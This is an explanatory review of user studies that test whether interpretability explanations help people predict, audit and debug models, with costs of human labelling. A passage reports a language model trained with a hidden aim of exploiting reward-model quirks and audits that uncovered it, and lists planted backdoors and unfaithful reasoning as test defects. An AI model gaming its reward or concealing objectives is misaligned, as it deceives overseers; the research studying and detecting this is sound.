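Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, but the difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The drop from 70% to 55% was too small to matter by the researchers' standard of two extra errors in 20. This suggests a threshold above 70%, below which almost nobody can use the heatmaps. Improving an explanation method's faithfulness score from 55% to 70% could therefore make no difference to its users. The threshold would probably vary with the task and the type of error.

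Even with perfect heatmaps, many people scored close to guessing while others did very well, so the average of 0.690 describes few of them. Some participants seem not to have understood what a heatmap was for. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across the four groups mentioned only the highlighted areas, not the line itself.

Because every group saw heatmaps, the study can't provide a utility figure. It also can't show whether the less accurate heatmaps were useless or drew attention away from the right place. Participants who saw the less accurate heatmaps often didn't notice that they were flawed. When the heatmaps were 55% correct, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% when the heatmaps were fully correct. Participants' self-ratings were related to their accuracy only in the group with perfect heatmaps.

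### Which step led to the next

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers may treat that text as an explanation. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* tests whether people can predict which earlier sentence, if removed, would change a later one. Its 80 participants did little better than guessing.

The researchers found the correct answers by testing the models. They took reasoning about school maths problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence changed in meaning, the deleted sentence had influenced it. Each question offered one sentence that had influenced the later one and three whose removal had not changed its meaning. Participants also saw the beginning of the rewritten sentence.

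One problem was about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began to write about something else. A reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that restates the distance, but deleting that sentence had no effect, possibly because the model could still read the distance in the original problem.

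Accuracy was 38% for reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for reasoning by Qwen3-32B, two openly available models. The Qwen3-32B figure is slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, so ordinary reading habits may have misled people about that model's reasoning. People who spent longer on a question did no better.

The experiment shows that a sentence's logical role is a poor guide to its influence on the next sentence. Deleting "let me break this down" changed what the model wrote next, but it may not have changed the final answer. People might be better at identifying the steps that the answer depends on, which the experiment didn't measure.

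### Prediction without understanding

People can get better at predicting a model's answers without understanding the model. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out that it is hard to make sure people base their predictions on the explanation and not on their knowledge of the world. An explanation can also add to that knowledge. If a model explains that a certain zoo has no seals, a reader can use that fact to predict the model's next answer about the zoo, even if the fact never influenced the model.

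Baer and colleagues' results support the objection even though general knowledge didn't help with their task. Of the 23 people in the perfect-heatmap group who predicted at least 80% of the outputs correctly, only 12 described the rule correctly, while nine described a wrong rule and two found no pattern. Some may have understood more than they could describe, since the shapes were unfamiliar. Others may have learned to link shapes with classes without working out why. Baer and colleagues treat prediction as one of several abilities that make up understanding.

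The usual reply is that prediction is the only test whose answers are fixed by the model itself. Baer and colleagues asked people to state the rule, which seems closer to a test of understanding, but they could mark the answers only because they had written the rule. For an ordinary model, nobody has a known rule to mark against. The reply also applies to tests of model parts in which people predict, for example, which texts activate a feature or what happens when researchers switch off a component.

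This is a good reason to keep using prediction tests, but on some inputs people can predict correctly without understanding the model. If someone wrongly thinks the AI in Baer and colleagues' task follows the line's overall trend, a falling line with a highlighted peak will reveal the mistake, but a rising one won't. Researchers can choose inputs that reveal such mistakes when they know which wrong rules people are likely to adopt.

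*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* offers some evidence that explanations can carry information about the model and not just about the world. It used language models as the predictors and found that, for every model tested, the model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its answers to altered questions. It also found that models had an advantage in explaining themselves, which suggests that their explanations contained information an outside observer couldn't supply. Because the predictors were language models, these results don't show whether people can use that information, and the two-point gain reported by Hong and Roth is not encouraging.

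How much the objection matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model may need only to predict its answers accurately, even if they can't say how they do it. A researcher who wants to repair the model also needs evidence from interventions to know which part causes the behaviour.

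## Predicting where a model will fail

Someone deciding whether to rely on a model mainly needs to know when it will be wrong. A person who always expects the right answer will predict most of a good model's outputs but none of its errors. Knowing how the model gets answers right may not help either, since the published IOI circuit reproduces almost all of GPT-2 small's right answers but few of its mistakes.

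### Three tasks and their answer keys

Researchers use three tasks to test whether explanations help people find errors:

| Task | What the person sees | What the person decides | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure prediction | The input, but not the output | Will the model get this wrong? | The correct answer and the model's output |
| Error spotting | The input and the output | Is this output wrong? | The correct answer |
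| Flaw finding | Many inputs and outputs, and sometimes the model itself | Does the model have a fault that affects many inputs, and what is it? | A flaw that the researchers already know about |

The answer key for failure prediction and error spotting is easy to make if someone knows the correct answer. The main difference between the two tasks is that in error spotting, people see the model's output and can check it. If they can solve the problem themselves, they may not need the explanation.

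Flaw finding is harder to score because researchers don't have a list of an ordinary model's flaws. They have to check whether each newly reported flaw is real, and they can't count the flaws that everyone missed. So they usually plant a flaw, for example by training a medical model on X-rays in which a hospital's tag gives away the diagnosis.

### Hits and false alarms

Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 inputs. A person who always answers "right" has an accuracy of 80% and finds no errors. Another person flags 28 inputs as likely failures:

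| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong (20) | 12 | 8 |
| Model right (80) | 16 | 64 |

This person's accuracy is only 76% (12 + 64 correct decisions), although they found more than half of the errors. Two rates describe their performance better:

hit rate = failures flagged ÷ all failures = 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60

false-alarm rate = successes flagged ÷ all successes = 16 ÷ 80 = 0.20

The model is wrong on 43% of the inputs this person flagged and 11% of the others. The two rates would be about equal if the person had flagged inputs at random, so the flags help predict where the model fails.

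Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it counts a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. Compared with always answering "right", the second person catches 12 errors but raises 16 false alarms. That is an improvement whenever a missed error is more than one and a third times as bad as a false alarm, as it surely is in most medical uses.

People also differ in how readily they flag anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates this readiness from the ability to tell failures from successes. It assumes that each input causes some degree of doubt, that failures cause more doubt on average, and that a person flags an input when their doubt passes a threshold. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the average doubt for failures and for successes, in standard deviations:

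d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0. For the person above, d′ is 0.25 − (−0.84), or about 1.1. A d′ of 0 means a person can't tell failures from successes.

The next table adds two people with the same d′ but different thresholds:

| | Failures flagged (of 20) | Successes flagged (of 80) | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
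| Reluctant to flag | 5 | 3 | 82% | 1.1 |
| The person above | 12 | 16 | 76% | 1.1 |
| Quick to flag | 17 | 38 | 59% | 1.1 |

Accuracy is highest for the person who misses 15 of the 20 errors. When failures are rare, an explanation can therefore raise accuracy just by making people more trusting. But d′ depends on the assumption that doubt follows bell curves of equal width, and it has no finite value when either rate is 0 or 1, which happens easily in a study with few failures. It also doesn't show where the threshold lies, so researchers should report both rates alongside it.

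### What balancing does to realism

Many studies, including Hase and Bansal's, balance failures and successes so that nobody scores well by always answering "right". With 50 of each and the same two rates, the person in the example would be 70% accurate. Balancing also makes the hit rate more precise. The 95% interval around 0.60 runs from about 0.39 to 0.78 with 20 failures, and from 0.46 to 0.72 with 50.

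Balancing the inputs makes the task less realistic. In the balanced study, the model is wrong on 75% of the inputs the person flags, compared with 43% in the original mix. If the model were right 98% of the time, only 6% of the flags would be correct, and a user might soon stop checking them. Researchers can calculate these figures for any failure rate if they assume that people would still flag the same share of the model's wrong answers and the same share of its right ones.

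The hit rate from a balanced study, in which half of the model's answers are wrong, may be too high for everyday use. People who notice how often the model is wrong will probably become more suspicious, which raises both hits and false alarms. In everyday use, long runs of right answers make people less watchful. Balancing works well for comparing explanations with one another, but a study that aims to predict how people will perform at work also needs a realistic mix of right and wrong answers.

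### From catching errors to fixing them

Barez proposes judging explanations by whether they help domain experts catch errors, and lists three measures:

- **Error detection rate:** the share of planted errors that experts find, which is the hit rate.
- **False-alarm rate:** how often the explanation leads experts to flag a correct prediction.
- **Detection speed:** how quickly they find the errors.

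He would compare experts who have the new explanation with experts who have none, and with others who see a heatmap or the model's own written reasoning. By this standard, an explanation that leads an expert to trust a wrong prediction has failed, even if the expert finds it satisfying. He also warns that experts who know they are in a study may say they are satisfied with an explanation that didn't help them. The detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, and speed means little without both, because an expert who flags every prediction will quickly catch every error but also flag every correct prediction.

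Catching an error is only part of repairing a model. To evaluate repairs, Barez and colleagues propose debugging utility, the increase in the share of errors that people fix when they have explanations. If people fix 9 of 20 errors with explanations and 5 of 20 without, debugging utility is 0.45 − 0.25, or 0.20. Researchers can't tell from this figure whether the explanation helped people notice the error, find its cause or choose a repair. It also leaves out new errors that a repair introduces, so researchers need to retest outputs that were right before. The figure is specific to the group of users tested because, as Barez and colleagues point out, an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers but not to experts in the subject, or the reverse.

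### The first failure prediction study

Failure prediction as a test of explanations goes back to *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018). The study used visual question answering (VQA), where a model answers questions about images, such as "What room is this?" An earlier version, *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), explains that participants weren't shown the model's answer because they could have checked it against the picture.

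The earlier version first measured what people expect of such a model before they know anything about it. In it, 88 online workers predicted whether the model would succeed on a total of 1,000 pairs of questions and images. They were right 59.88% of the time, slightly less often than if they had always predicted success (61.52%). They were too optimistic, predicting success 75% of the time, and often expected it on questions whose answer was a number, although models of that period were bad at counting.

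These figures imply a hit rate of about 0.30 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.21, so d′ was roughly 0.3. The workers were slightly able to tell failures from successes, but their accuracy did not show this. Chandrasekaran and colleagues reached the same conclusion by weighting failures and successes equally. On that measure, the workers scored 54.24%, while always predicting success would score 50%.

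The main study tested whether people could learn to do better. Each worker saw a single question with 100 different images, 50 for training and 50 for the test. Some learned after each training image whether the model had been right. Some saw one of three kinds of explanation:

- **Confidence:** a bar chart of the model's confidence in its five likeliest answers, without the answers themselves.
- **Attention maps:** the parts of the image and the words of the question to which the model gave most weight.
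- **Grad-CAM:** a heatmap of the image regions that most influenced the model's likeliest answer.

A total of 280 workers took part in this task and a second one, in which people predicted the model's exact answer. In failure prediction, always answering "correct" would have scored 58.29%. Workers without feedback scored 62.66%, and feedback during training added 13.09 percentage points. Explanations made no significant difference, whether workers saw them along with feedback, only during training, or only in the test with no earlier feedback.

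The effect of feedback is hard to interpret because each person saw only one question, and some may just have learned how often the model got that question right. Someone who noticed that it usually failed at "How many people are there?" could have scored well by answering "wrong" every time, without knowing which images it would get wrong. The overall baseline of 58% doesn't rule this out, because the model's success rate may have differed a lot between the study's seven questions.

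The null result for explanations is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the earlier version, only two people per question tested each kind of explanation, or 14 people per kind in failure prediction. A sample that small could have missed a useful effect of several points.

Some automatic tests suggest why the explanations didn't help. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained a small network to predict failures from the same five confidence values that people saw, and it reached only 61%, so there was little to learn from the bar chart. A network that received the question and the Grad-CAM heatmap reached 73%, compared with 65% for one that received the question and general image features. The heatmaps therefore probably did contain information about failures, but the network had roughly 81,000 examples to learn how to use it, while people had 50. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves,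 they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

### Explanations that argue for an answer

Language models can make errors harder to spot by fluently defending a wrong answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates, who could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Those who saw only the answer and said they didn't know how to solve the problem were right 47% of the time, about the same as guessing.

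Each participant judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people. The rates and d′ in the table follow from the shares of right and wrong answers that each group accepted:

| What the group saw | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.2 | – |
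| Answer and full reasoning | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 57% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.4 | 64% |
| Answer and argument for it | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.4 | 83% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 72% |

Participants rated whether each explanation helped them understand how DeepSeek R1 had reached its answer. DeepSeek R1's own reasoning got the worst ratings. The one-sided argument got the best ratings but exposed the fewest errors. A different model wrote that argument afterwards, so there was little reason to think it described how DeepSeek R1 had worked.

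Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but d′, which measures that ability, was just as high for the full reasoning. The two-sided explanation had the highest hit rate. People who read the full reasoning caught no more errors than people who saw only the answer, but they rejected far fewer right answers. The better choice depends on whether missed errors or false alarms do more harm.

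The study is also too small to settle the ranking. Each hit rate comes from about 100 judgements, so the two-sided explanation's gain of about 7 points over the answer alone could be anything from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 21. Accounting for each person making several judgements would widen the range further.

The evidence that explanations made people accept more wrong answers is weak for the same reason. Participants accepted 54% of wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 54% with the full reasoning and 58% with the one-sided argument. Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The group without explanations did worst on this measure, at 47%, because it also rejected so many right answers.

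People who read the full reasoning seem to have used its quality to judge whether the answer was correct. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the reasoning helpful and 36% when they didn't. Their judgements were correct more often when they didn't find the reasoning helpful (67%) than when they did (56%).

### Checking an answer against its source

Errors are much easier to spot when the explanation points to something people can check. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that answers questions about scanned pages. The model makes a heatmap of relevant areas, draws a rectangle around the predicted location of the answer, and reads the answer only from inside that rectangle. In one case, it was asked for a publication expense and gave 10,646, but the correct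 figure, 10,596, was legible inside the rectangle. In another, it gave a bill's total as $1,000.00 although its rectangle contained no readable text.

Seventeen participants, mostly students, first judged six answers, four right and two wrong, with the explanations in view. They identified 88% of the right answers and 91% of the wrong ones, which gives a hit rate of 0.91 for detecting wrong answers, a false-alarm rate of 0.12, and a d′ of about 2.5.

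Participants then saw six more pages without the model's answers and tried to answer the questions from the explanations. They recovered the correct answer 88% of the time when the model had been right and 15% of the time when it had been wrong. Indrehus and colleagues take this gap as evidence that the explanations are useful and don't create false confidence. Participants' average confidence, on a scale of 1 to 7, was 6.40 when the model had been right and 3.35 when it had been wrong, so a user might take an unconvincing rectangle as a warning that the model is wrong.

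Still, the second part wasn't a failure prediction task, because nobody asked participants whether the model would be wrong. A rate of 0.15 mostly shows that the rectangle was in the wrong place or didn't contain enough information. That would be good if people then searched the rest of the page, and bad if they gave up or copied whatever the rectangle contained.

The explanations may have contributed little to the high scores in the first part. Participants could see the page and read the answer for themselves, and the study describes no group that worked without explanations. The hit rate is also based on only two wrong answers, which every participant saw, so two unusually obvious mistakes would be enough to produce it. The study also made the model look more accurate than it was on one of the benchmarks that Indrehus and colleagues used, because two thirds of the answers in the study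 were right, compared with about 40% on that benchmark.

### Finding a model's weak regions

A person who spots wrong answers one at a time may not notice what they have in common. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could identify the conditions under which a model fails. The researchers trained a model to predict hourly bike rentals from the weather, the season and the time of day. They deliberately used too little data, so that the model learned some implausible patterns, such as more rentals in very strong wind.

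This let them identify the model's flaws without planting each one by hand. They trained a second model on all the data and counted the regions where the two models disagreed most as weak. The method works only if the second model is right in those regions, but the flaws are closer to natural ones because they arose from ordinary training on poor data.

All 42 participants saw plots of how each factor changed the model's predictions. They practised on 16 cases, with feedback on the model's accuracy and their own. Half could also consult written questions and answers about the plots, and the other half could ask a chatbot their own questions. Later, without this help, they answered eight multiple-choice questions about where the model made large errors.

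The chatbot group got 34% right and the other group 31%, while guessing would give 17%. Both scores amount to between two and three correct answers out of eight, so most people missed most of the weak regions. The difference was not significant. Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a larger study to change this result much, but their figures are compatible with an advantage of about ten percentage points for the chatbot, which would matter when scores are this low.

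Participants also predicted rentals more accurately than the model, with an average error of 99 bikes against 121. Common sense about cycling may explain this and some of the correct answers about weak regions, since people know without seeing a plot that strong winds discourage cycling. A group without plots would have helped to show how much the explanations contributed. In their full study, Kruschel and colleagues plan to vary the plots and add a group without assistance.

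They also plan to use a more realistic error rate. The model predicted half of the practice cases badly, which they acknowledge may have skewed participants' views of its reliability.

### Planted defects in image models

The evidence that explanations help people find a model's flaws once came largely from demonstrations. In a well-known example from 2016, a heatmap-like explanation showed that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* whether explanations would help someone who didn't already know what to look for.

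They trained image classifiers to rely on one of three false clues: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. For example, they put a hospital tag on every hand X-ray from a child who hadn't reached puberty. To confirm that a model relied on the clue, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes and measured how often the model switched to the class associated with the clue. They called a model flawed if it switched more than 85% of the time and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every clue and class. Researchers need the flawed models to measure hits and the normal ones to measure false alarms.

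Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, then assessed classifiers of dog breeds. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for use and gave their reasons. Some saw only the model's predictions, and others also saw heatmaps or one of two other kinds of explanation:

- **Concept scores**, which measure how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user has chosen in advance.
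- **Influential training images**, the ones that did most to shape the prediction.

The researchers told only one of two groups about possible false clues. None of the explanations helped the uninformed group detect the flawed models. Only the concept scores helped the informed group, and only for clues that people could see.

Tests without participants point to two reasons. An engineer who doesn't know about the tag will probably inspect ordinary images that lack it, and on those images the explanations of flawed and normal models were often too similar to reveal the flaw. Heatmaps also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a clue when it didn't.

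Concept scores are limited here because a user has to think of the hospital tag before testing for it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a suspicion about a visible clue but are unreliable for discovering one. A user who already suspects the tag can more simply add it to some images and see whether the predictions change. The researchers used this test to establish which models were flawed.

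These results are partly dated, since the study tested image classifiers and methods from before SAEs. Later tools can list the features a model uses without anyone having to suggest them. Researchers have begun to test, on language models, whether this helps people find flaws they don't expect.

### Teams that audit a language model

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave human teams a harder search. They trained a language model with the hidden aim of pleasing reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The training included invented documents about the quirks of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate, and the model learned to exploit these quirks. It also exploited quirks that its training had never rewarded, which suggested a general aim rather than a collection of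 separate habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the aim was. Three had access to the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the aim. They used SAEs, searches of the training data and conversations designed to expose it. The fourth team could only converse with the model and didn't find the aim.

This is encouraging evidence that people can find a flaw nobody has described to them. It is weaker evidence about the value of explanations, because the successful teams had both the training data and the model's internals, and either might have been enough. Comparing teams that had the data and SAEs with teams that had the data but no SAEs would separate the two effects. With only four teams, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Because every team investigated the same flawed model, the exercise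 also can't show how often a team would report a hidden aim in a model that had none.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

Barez proposes a wider set of planted defects for testing interpretability tools:

- a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when a secret trigger appears in the input
- a bias against a particular group of people
- false facts edited into the model's memory
- written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer

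For the backdoor, the system under test has to detect the abnormal behaviour without instructions on what to look for, and its explanation has to alert a human reviewer. This is a plan for experiments, with no results yet.

Failures to find planted flaws are more informative than successes. If people can't find a flaw that changes a model's prediction more than 85% of the time, they are unlikely to find a weaker one of the same kind with the same tool. Finding a planted flaw is weaker evidence that they would find a natural one, because planted flaws are usually strong and separate from one another, and researchers may choose flaws that suit the tool. Participants also tend to search harder when they suspect a planted flaw.

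Some natural flaws resemble planted ones. Adebayo and colleagues cite a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on which scanner had taken the X-ray, which is much like relying on a hospital tag. Other natural flaws may be weak tendencies spread over many kinds of input, or combinations of several causes with no single correct description. Researchers can make tests with planted flaws more realistic by varying the strength of the flaws, having someone other than the tool's developers choose them, and including clean models without telling participants how many there are.

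Researchers can also partly test natural flaws directly. If a reported flaw is that the model does worse on X-rays from one scanner, for instance, they can check this on new images. Checking reports this way shows what share of the reported flaws are real. It can't give a hit rate, the share of all flaws that were found, because researchers don't know how many were missed.

If two teams search for flaws independently, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one team finds 10 real flaws, another finds 8, and 4 appear on both lists. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, or 40%. If its 8 flaws are also 40% of the total, there are about 20 flaws. The teams found 14 between them, so about 6 remain. But some flaws are easier to find than others, and both teams will tend to find those, so the true number left is probably higher.

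## What human judgements cost, and when a language model can replace them

Paying a second team to look for flaws that the first one missed roughly doubles the cost of a search. Judging features and circuits is expensive because a model has far more parts than most researchers can pay people to examine.

### A budget for features and for circuits

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* reports that the crowdworkers who labelled MILANNOTATIONS took about 30 seconds per label and earned $0.08 for each, or $9.60 an hour. The first two rows of the table use that rate.

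| Task | Judgements | Time | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 features, three labels each | 3,000 | 25 hours | $240 |
| 16,384 features (one SAE), three labels each | 49,152 | 410 hours | $3,900 |
| 163 circuit components, two experts each | 326 | 54 hours | $2,700 |

The last row covers the 163 components in Khan and colleagues' benchmark, assuming that an expert needs 10 minutes per component and earns $50 an hour. On those assumptions, one expert verdict costs about 100 times as much as one crowdworker's label.

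The figure of 10 minutes a component could be far off, because reported expert times vary widely. The researchers who tested DECODE spent little more than a minute on each feature they categorised by hand. Patel and colleagues put sorting one attribution graph at one to two hours, and Bai and colleagues' experts needed 2.2 hours per project. The two experts would need 27 hours in total at 5 minutes a component, and 163 hours at 30 minutes.

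Even at DECODE's pace, one person would need eight to ten working weeks to label all 16,384 features, so the tool uses a classifier to extend a few hand labels to the rest.

Automatic labels aren't always cheaper than crowdworkers' labels. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran MAIA, a system in which a language model experiments with images before it describes a neuron. Labelling 100 neurons cost $65 in one network and $116 in another, or $0.65 and $1.16 per neuron. Three human labels cost $0.24 at the MILANNOTATIONS rate. The MAIA figures are for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so they are a poor guide to today's prices.

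Testing a label properly costs much more than writing one. In the final version of *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that checking one description of one neuron against 50,000 images would cost about $600, and that checking a few thousand neurons would cost around $1 million. They developed two methods to reduce the cost.

### Choosing which images to show

Each description gets a score based on two numbers per image: the neuron's activation, and a 1 or 0 for whether the image shows what the description names. Both numbers are rescaled to standard deviations above or below their averages. The score is the correlation:

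correlation = average over all images of (activation × presence)

A description scores well if the neuron is strongly active on images that fit it and much less active on the rest. A description that fits only the images that activate the neuron most scores badly.

Most concepts are too rare for researchers to save money by checking a random sample of images. A single class in this dataset, such as one species of lizard, appears in 50 of the 50,000 images. A random sample of 180 images has an 84% chance of containing none of them, in which case it is impossible to calculate a correlation.

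The first method, importance sampling, deliberately picks the images that matter most and corrects for having done so:

1. SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, guesses how likely each image is to show the concept.
2. A program multiplies each guess by the neuron's activation, after rescaling both. The further the product is from zero, the likelier the program is to choose that image.
3. The program mixes in some plain random sampling, so that one draw in five ignores these products.
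4. Raters look at the chosen images, 15 at a time, and select those that show the concept.
5. Each answer gets the weight p ÷ q, where p is the image's chance of selection in a plain random draw and q is its actual chance.

A small example shows what the weights do. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images show a lizard. SigLIP flags 100 images, which include 9 of the lizards. A researcher draws 50 times from the flagged images and 50 times from the other 900:

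| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Draws | 50 | 50 |
| Lizards expected in those draws | 4.5 | 0.056 |
| Weight of each answer | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Weighted lizards | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Without weights, the researcher would expect 4.6 lizards in 100 draws and conclude that 4.6% of the images show one. The weighted total is 1 in 100, which is correct. The same happens with any quantity:

expected weighted value = Σ q × (p ÷ q) × value = Σ p × value

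The chance q cancels out, so SigLIP's mistakes don't bias the average. The random draws in step 3 ensure that every image can appear and that no answer gets a weight above 5. The final correlation is only approximately unbiased, because the researchers divide by a standard deviation estimated from the same sample.

In Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, importance sampling matched the accuracy of random sampling with about a thirteenth as many images. Bad guesses by SigLIP don't bias the result, but they make the reduction in images smaller. For the roughly half of neurons whose concept SigLIP recognised almost perfectly, a sample of 180 images gave an average error of 9%, compared with 68% for random sampling. For neurons whose concept SigLIP recognised little better than chance, both methods had an error of 27%.

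### Merging noisy answers

When a concept is rare, crowdworkers' mistakes far outnumber their correct selections. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, gave wrong answers about 23% of the time. A worker with that error rate who checked 50,000 images for a concept that appears in 50 of them would correctly select about 38 and wrongly select about 11,500.

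To account for labelling errors, the researchers combine people's answers using Bayes' rule instead of the usual majority vote. They start with the probability that an image shows the concept before anyone has looked at it, which is either 5% for every image or an estimate from SigLIP. With a 23% error rate, each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.77 ÷ 0.23, or about 3.3, and each "no" divides them by the same amount. The resulting probability replaces the 1 or 0 in the correlation.

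| Starting probability | After three "yes" answers | After two "yes" and one "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (same for every image) | 66% | 15% |
| 60% (SigLIP thinks it likely) | 98% | 83% |
| 0.1% (SigLIP is almost sure it is absent) | 4% | 0.3% |

Majority vote would count all six cases as a definite "yes". When a concept is rare and raters are often wrong, two votes out of three are weak evidence, and Bayes' rule takes that into account. But the last row shows that SigLIP's guess can outweigh three raters who agree. A bad guess therefore changes the answer here, whereas in importance sampling it only wastes money.

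The calculation also assumes that raters err independently and equally often on every image. The researchers tried letting the error rate vary by image, but that version did slightly worse in their tests.

Merging answers this way cut the number of ratings needed to about a third, and the two methods together cut costs about 40-fold. A study of 1,000 neuron-description pairs, with 180 images per pair and three raters per image, cost $2,160. The researchers estimate that it would have cost about $90,000 without the two methods.

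These factors are uncertain. The 2025 version of the paper estimated the combined saving at about 150-fold, using a rater error rate of 13% that came from only five neurons. The final version used ten neurons and got an error rate of 23%.

### Which description method won

The study compared five automatic methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers. The last two columns show the average correlation, first using SigLIP's starting probabilities and then using a starting probability of 5% for every image.

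| Method | How it finds a description | SigLIP's probabilities | 5% throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fits the neuron's whole range of activations, using SigLIP's labels | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches activations with concepts, using CLIP | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| INVERT | Searches the dataset's own class labels | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| MAIA | A language model runs experiments | 0.11 | 0.07 |
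| Describe-and-Dissect | Language models summarise the strongest examples | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Even the best method scores low on a scale that goes up to 1. Oikarinen and colleagues think Linear Explanations scored highest because it is the only one of the five methods that fits the whole range of activations. They suggest that the two methods based on language models scored lower because they focus on the highest activations, which makes their descriptions too specific, and because the descriptions vary more in quality.

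SigLIP may also have inflated the win, because it supplied both the labels that Linear Explanations learned from and the starting probabilities in the evaluation. If SigLIP wrongly detects a concept in certain images, the winning description and the scoring will share the mistake. When every starting probability was set to 5% instead, Linear Explanations still came first, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect shrank from 0.07 to under 0.02 and was not statistically significant for either network. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the scoring with a newer model, SigLIP 2, but this is a weak check because the two models are closely related.

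### Careless, tired and assisted raters

The crowdworkers in that study earned $0.05 for checking 15 images, which took about 15 seconds. Although they all had more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%, they were wrong almost a quarter of the time. On the same ten test neurons, three of the paper's authors agreed with each other much more (a kappa of 0.77) than the crowdworkers did (0.40). Some crowdworkers were probably careless, since pay per task rewards speed.

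Carelessness can be hard to detect when most answers are "no", because a worker who selects nothing will be right about nearly every image in a random sample. Importance sampling helps a little because more of the images show the concept. High approval rates alone are evidently not enough, so researchers can also include items with known answers, or require a qualification test, as the MILANNOTATIONS team did.

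Fatigue matters more in long tasks, such as predicting whether a feature is active on hundreds of passages. A tired rater may become stricter or start accepting whatever looks plausible. If the rater judges one method's features in the morning and another's in the afternoon, this change in standards will look like a difference between the methods. Putting the items in random order prevents that, and repeating a few early items at the end shows how far the rater's standards have drifted.

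Authors are attractive raters because they are careful and cheap, but when they rate their own method's descriptions, they know which result they want. Blinding helps only if the methods don't have recognisable styles, and an author who has read hundreds of descriptions by their own system will often recognise one.

Crowdworkers may also pass the work to a chatbot. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33 to 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk used a language model when asked to summarise research abstracts, a task similar to free-text labelling. In a follow-up study the share was around 30%, and fell by about half when the researchers asked workers not to use a model and made it harder to do so, for instance by disabling copy and paste. AI agents can now complete whole questionnaires. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential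 Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that passed 99.8% of attention checks, so passing such a check is no longer good evidence that a person is answering.

Language model answers submitted as human judgements are especially damaging in a study meant to show that a language model can replace people. The study then partly compares models with each other and will overstate the agreement. Recruiting known participants and watching them work avoids this but costs more.

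Researchers also have to choose what kind of expert they need. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that crowdworkers may favour simple descriptions over ones that require specialist knowledge, regardless of which is more accurate. A doctor can tell whether the passages that activate a feature in a medical model all describe complications of diabetes, which an interpretability researcher usually can't. But the researcher is better placed to notice when an ablation result has another explanation. Evaluating a circuit in a medical model requires both experts, and ideally each judges only the part of the claim that falls within their expertise.

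### How well models agree with people

A language model only has to match ordinary raters to be worth considering, which is much easier than being right. The Mechanical Turk tests give a rough break-even point for images. Scoring descriptions with SigLIP alone was about as accurate as combining 800 human ratings per description without SigLIP, or 100 with it. Human ratings alone became the best choice only above about 1,000 ratings, or $4, per description. The concepts were familiar ImageNet classes that SigLIP recognises well, so the break-even point would be lower for unusual ones.

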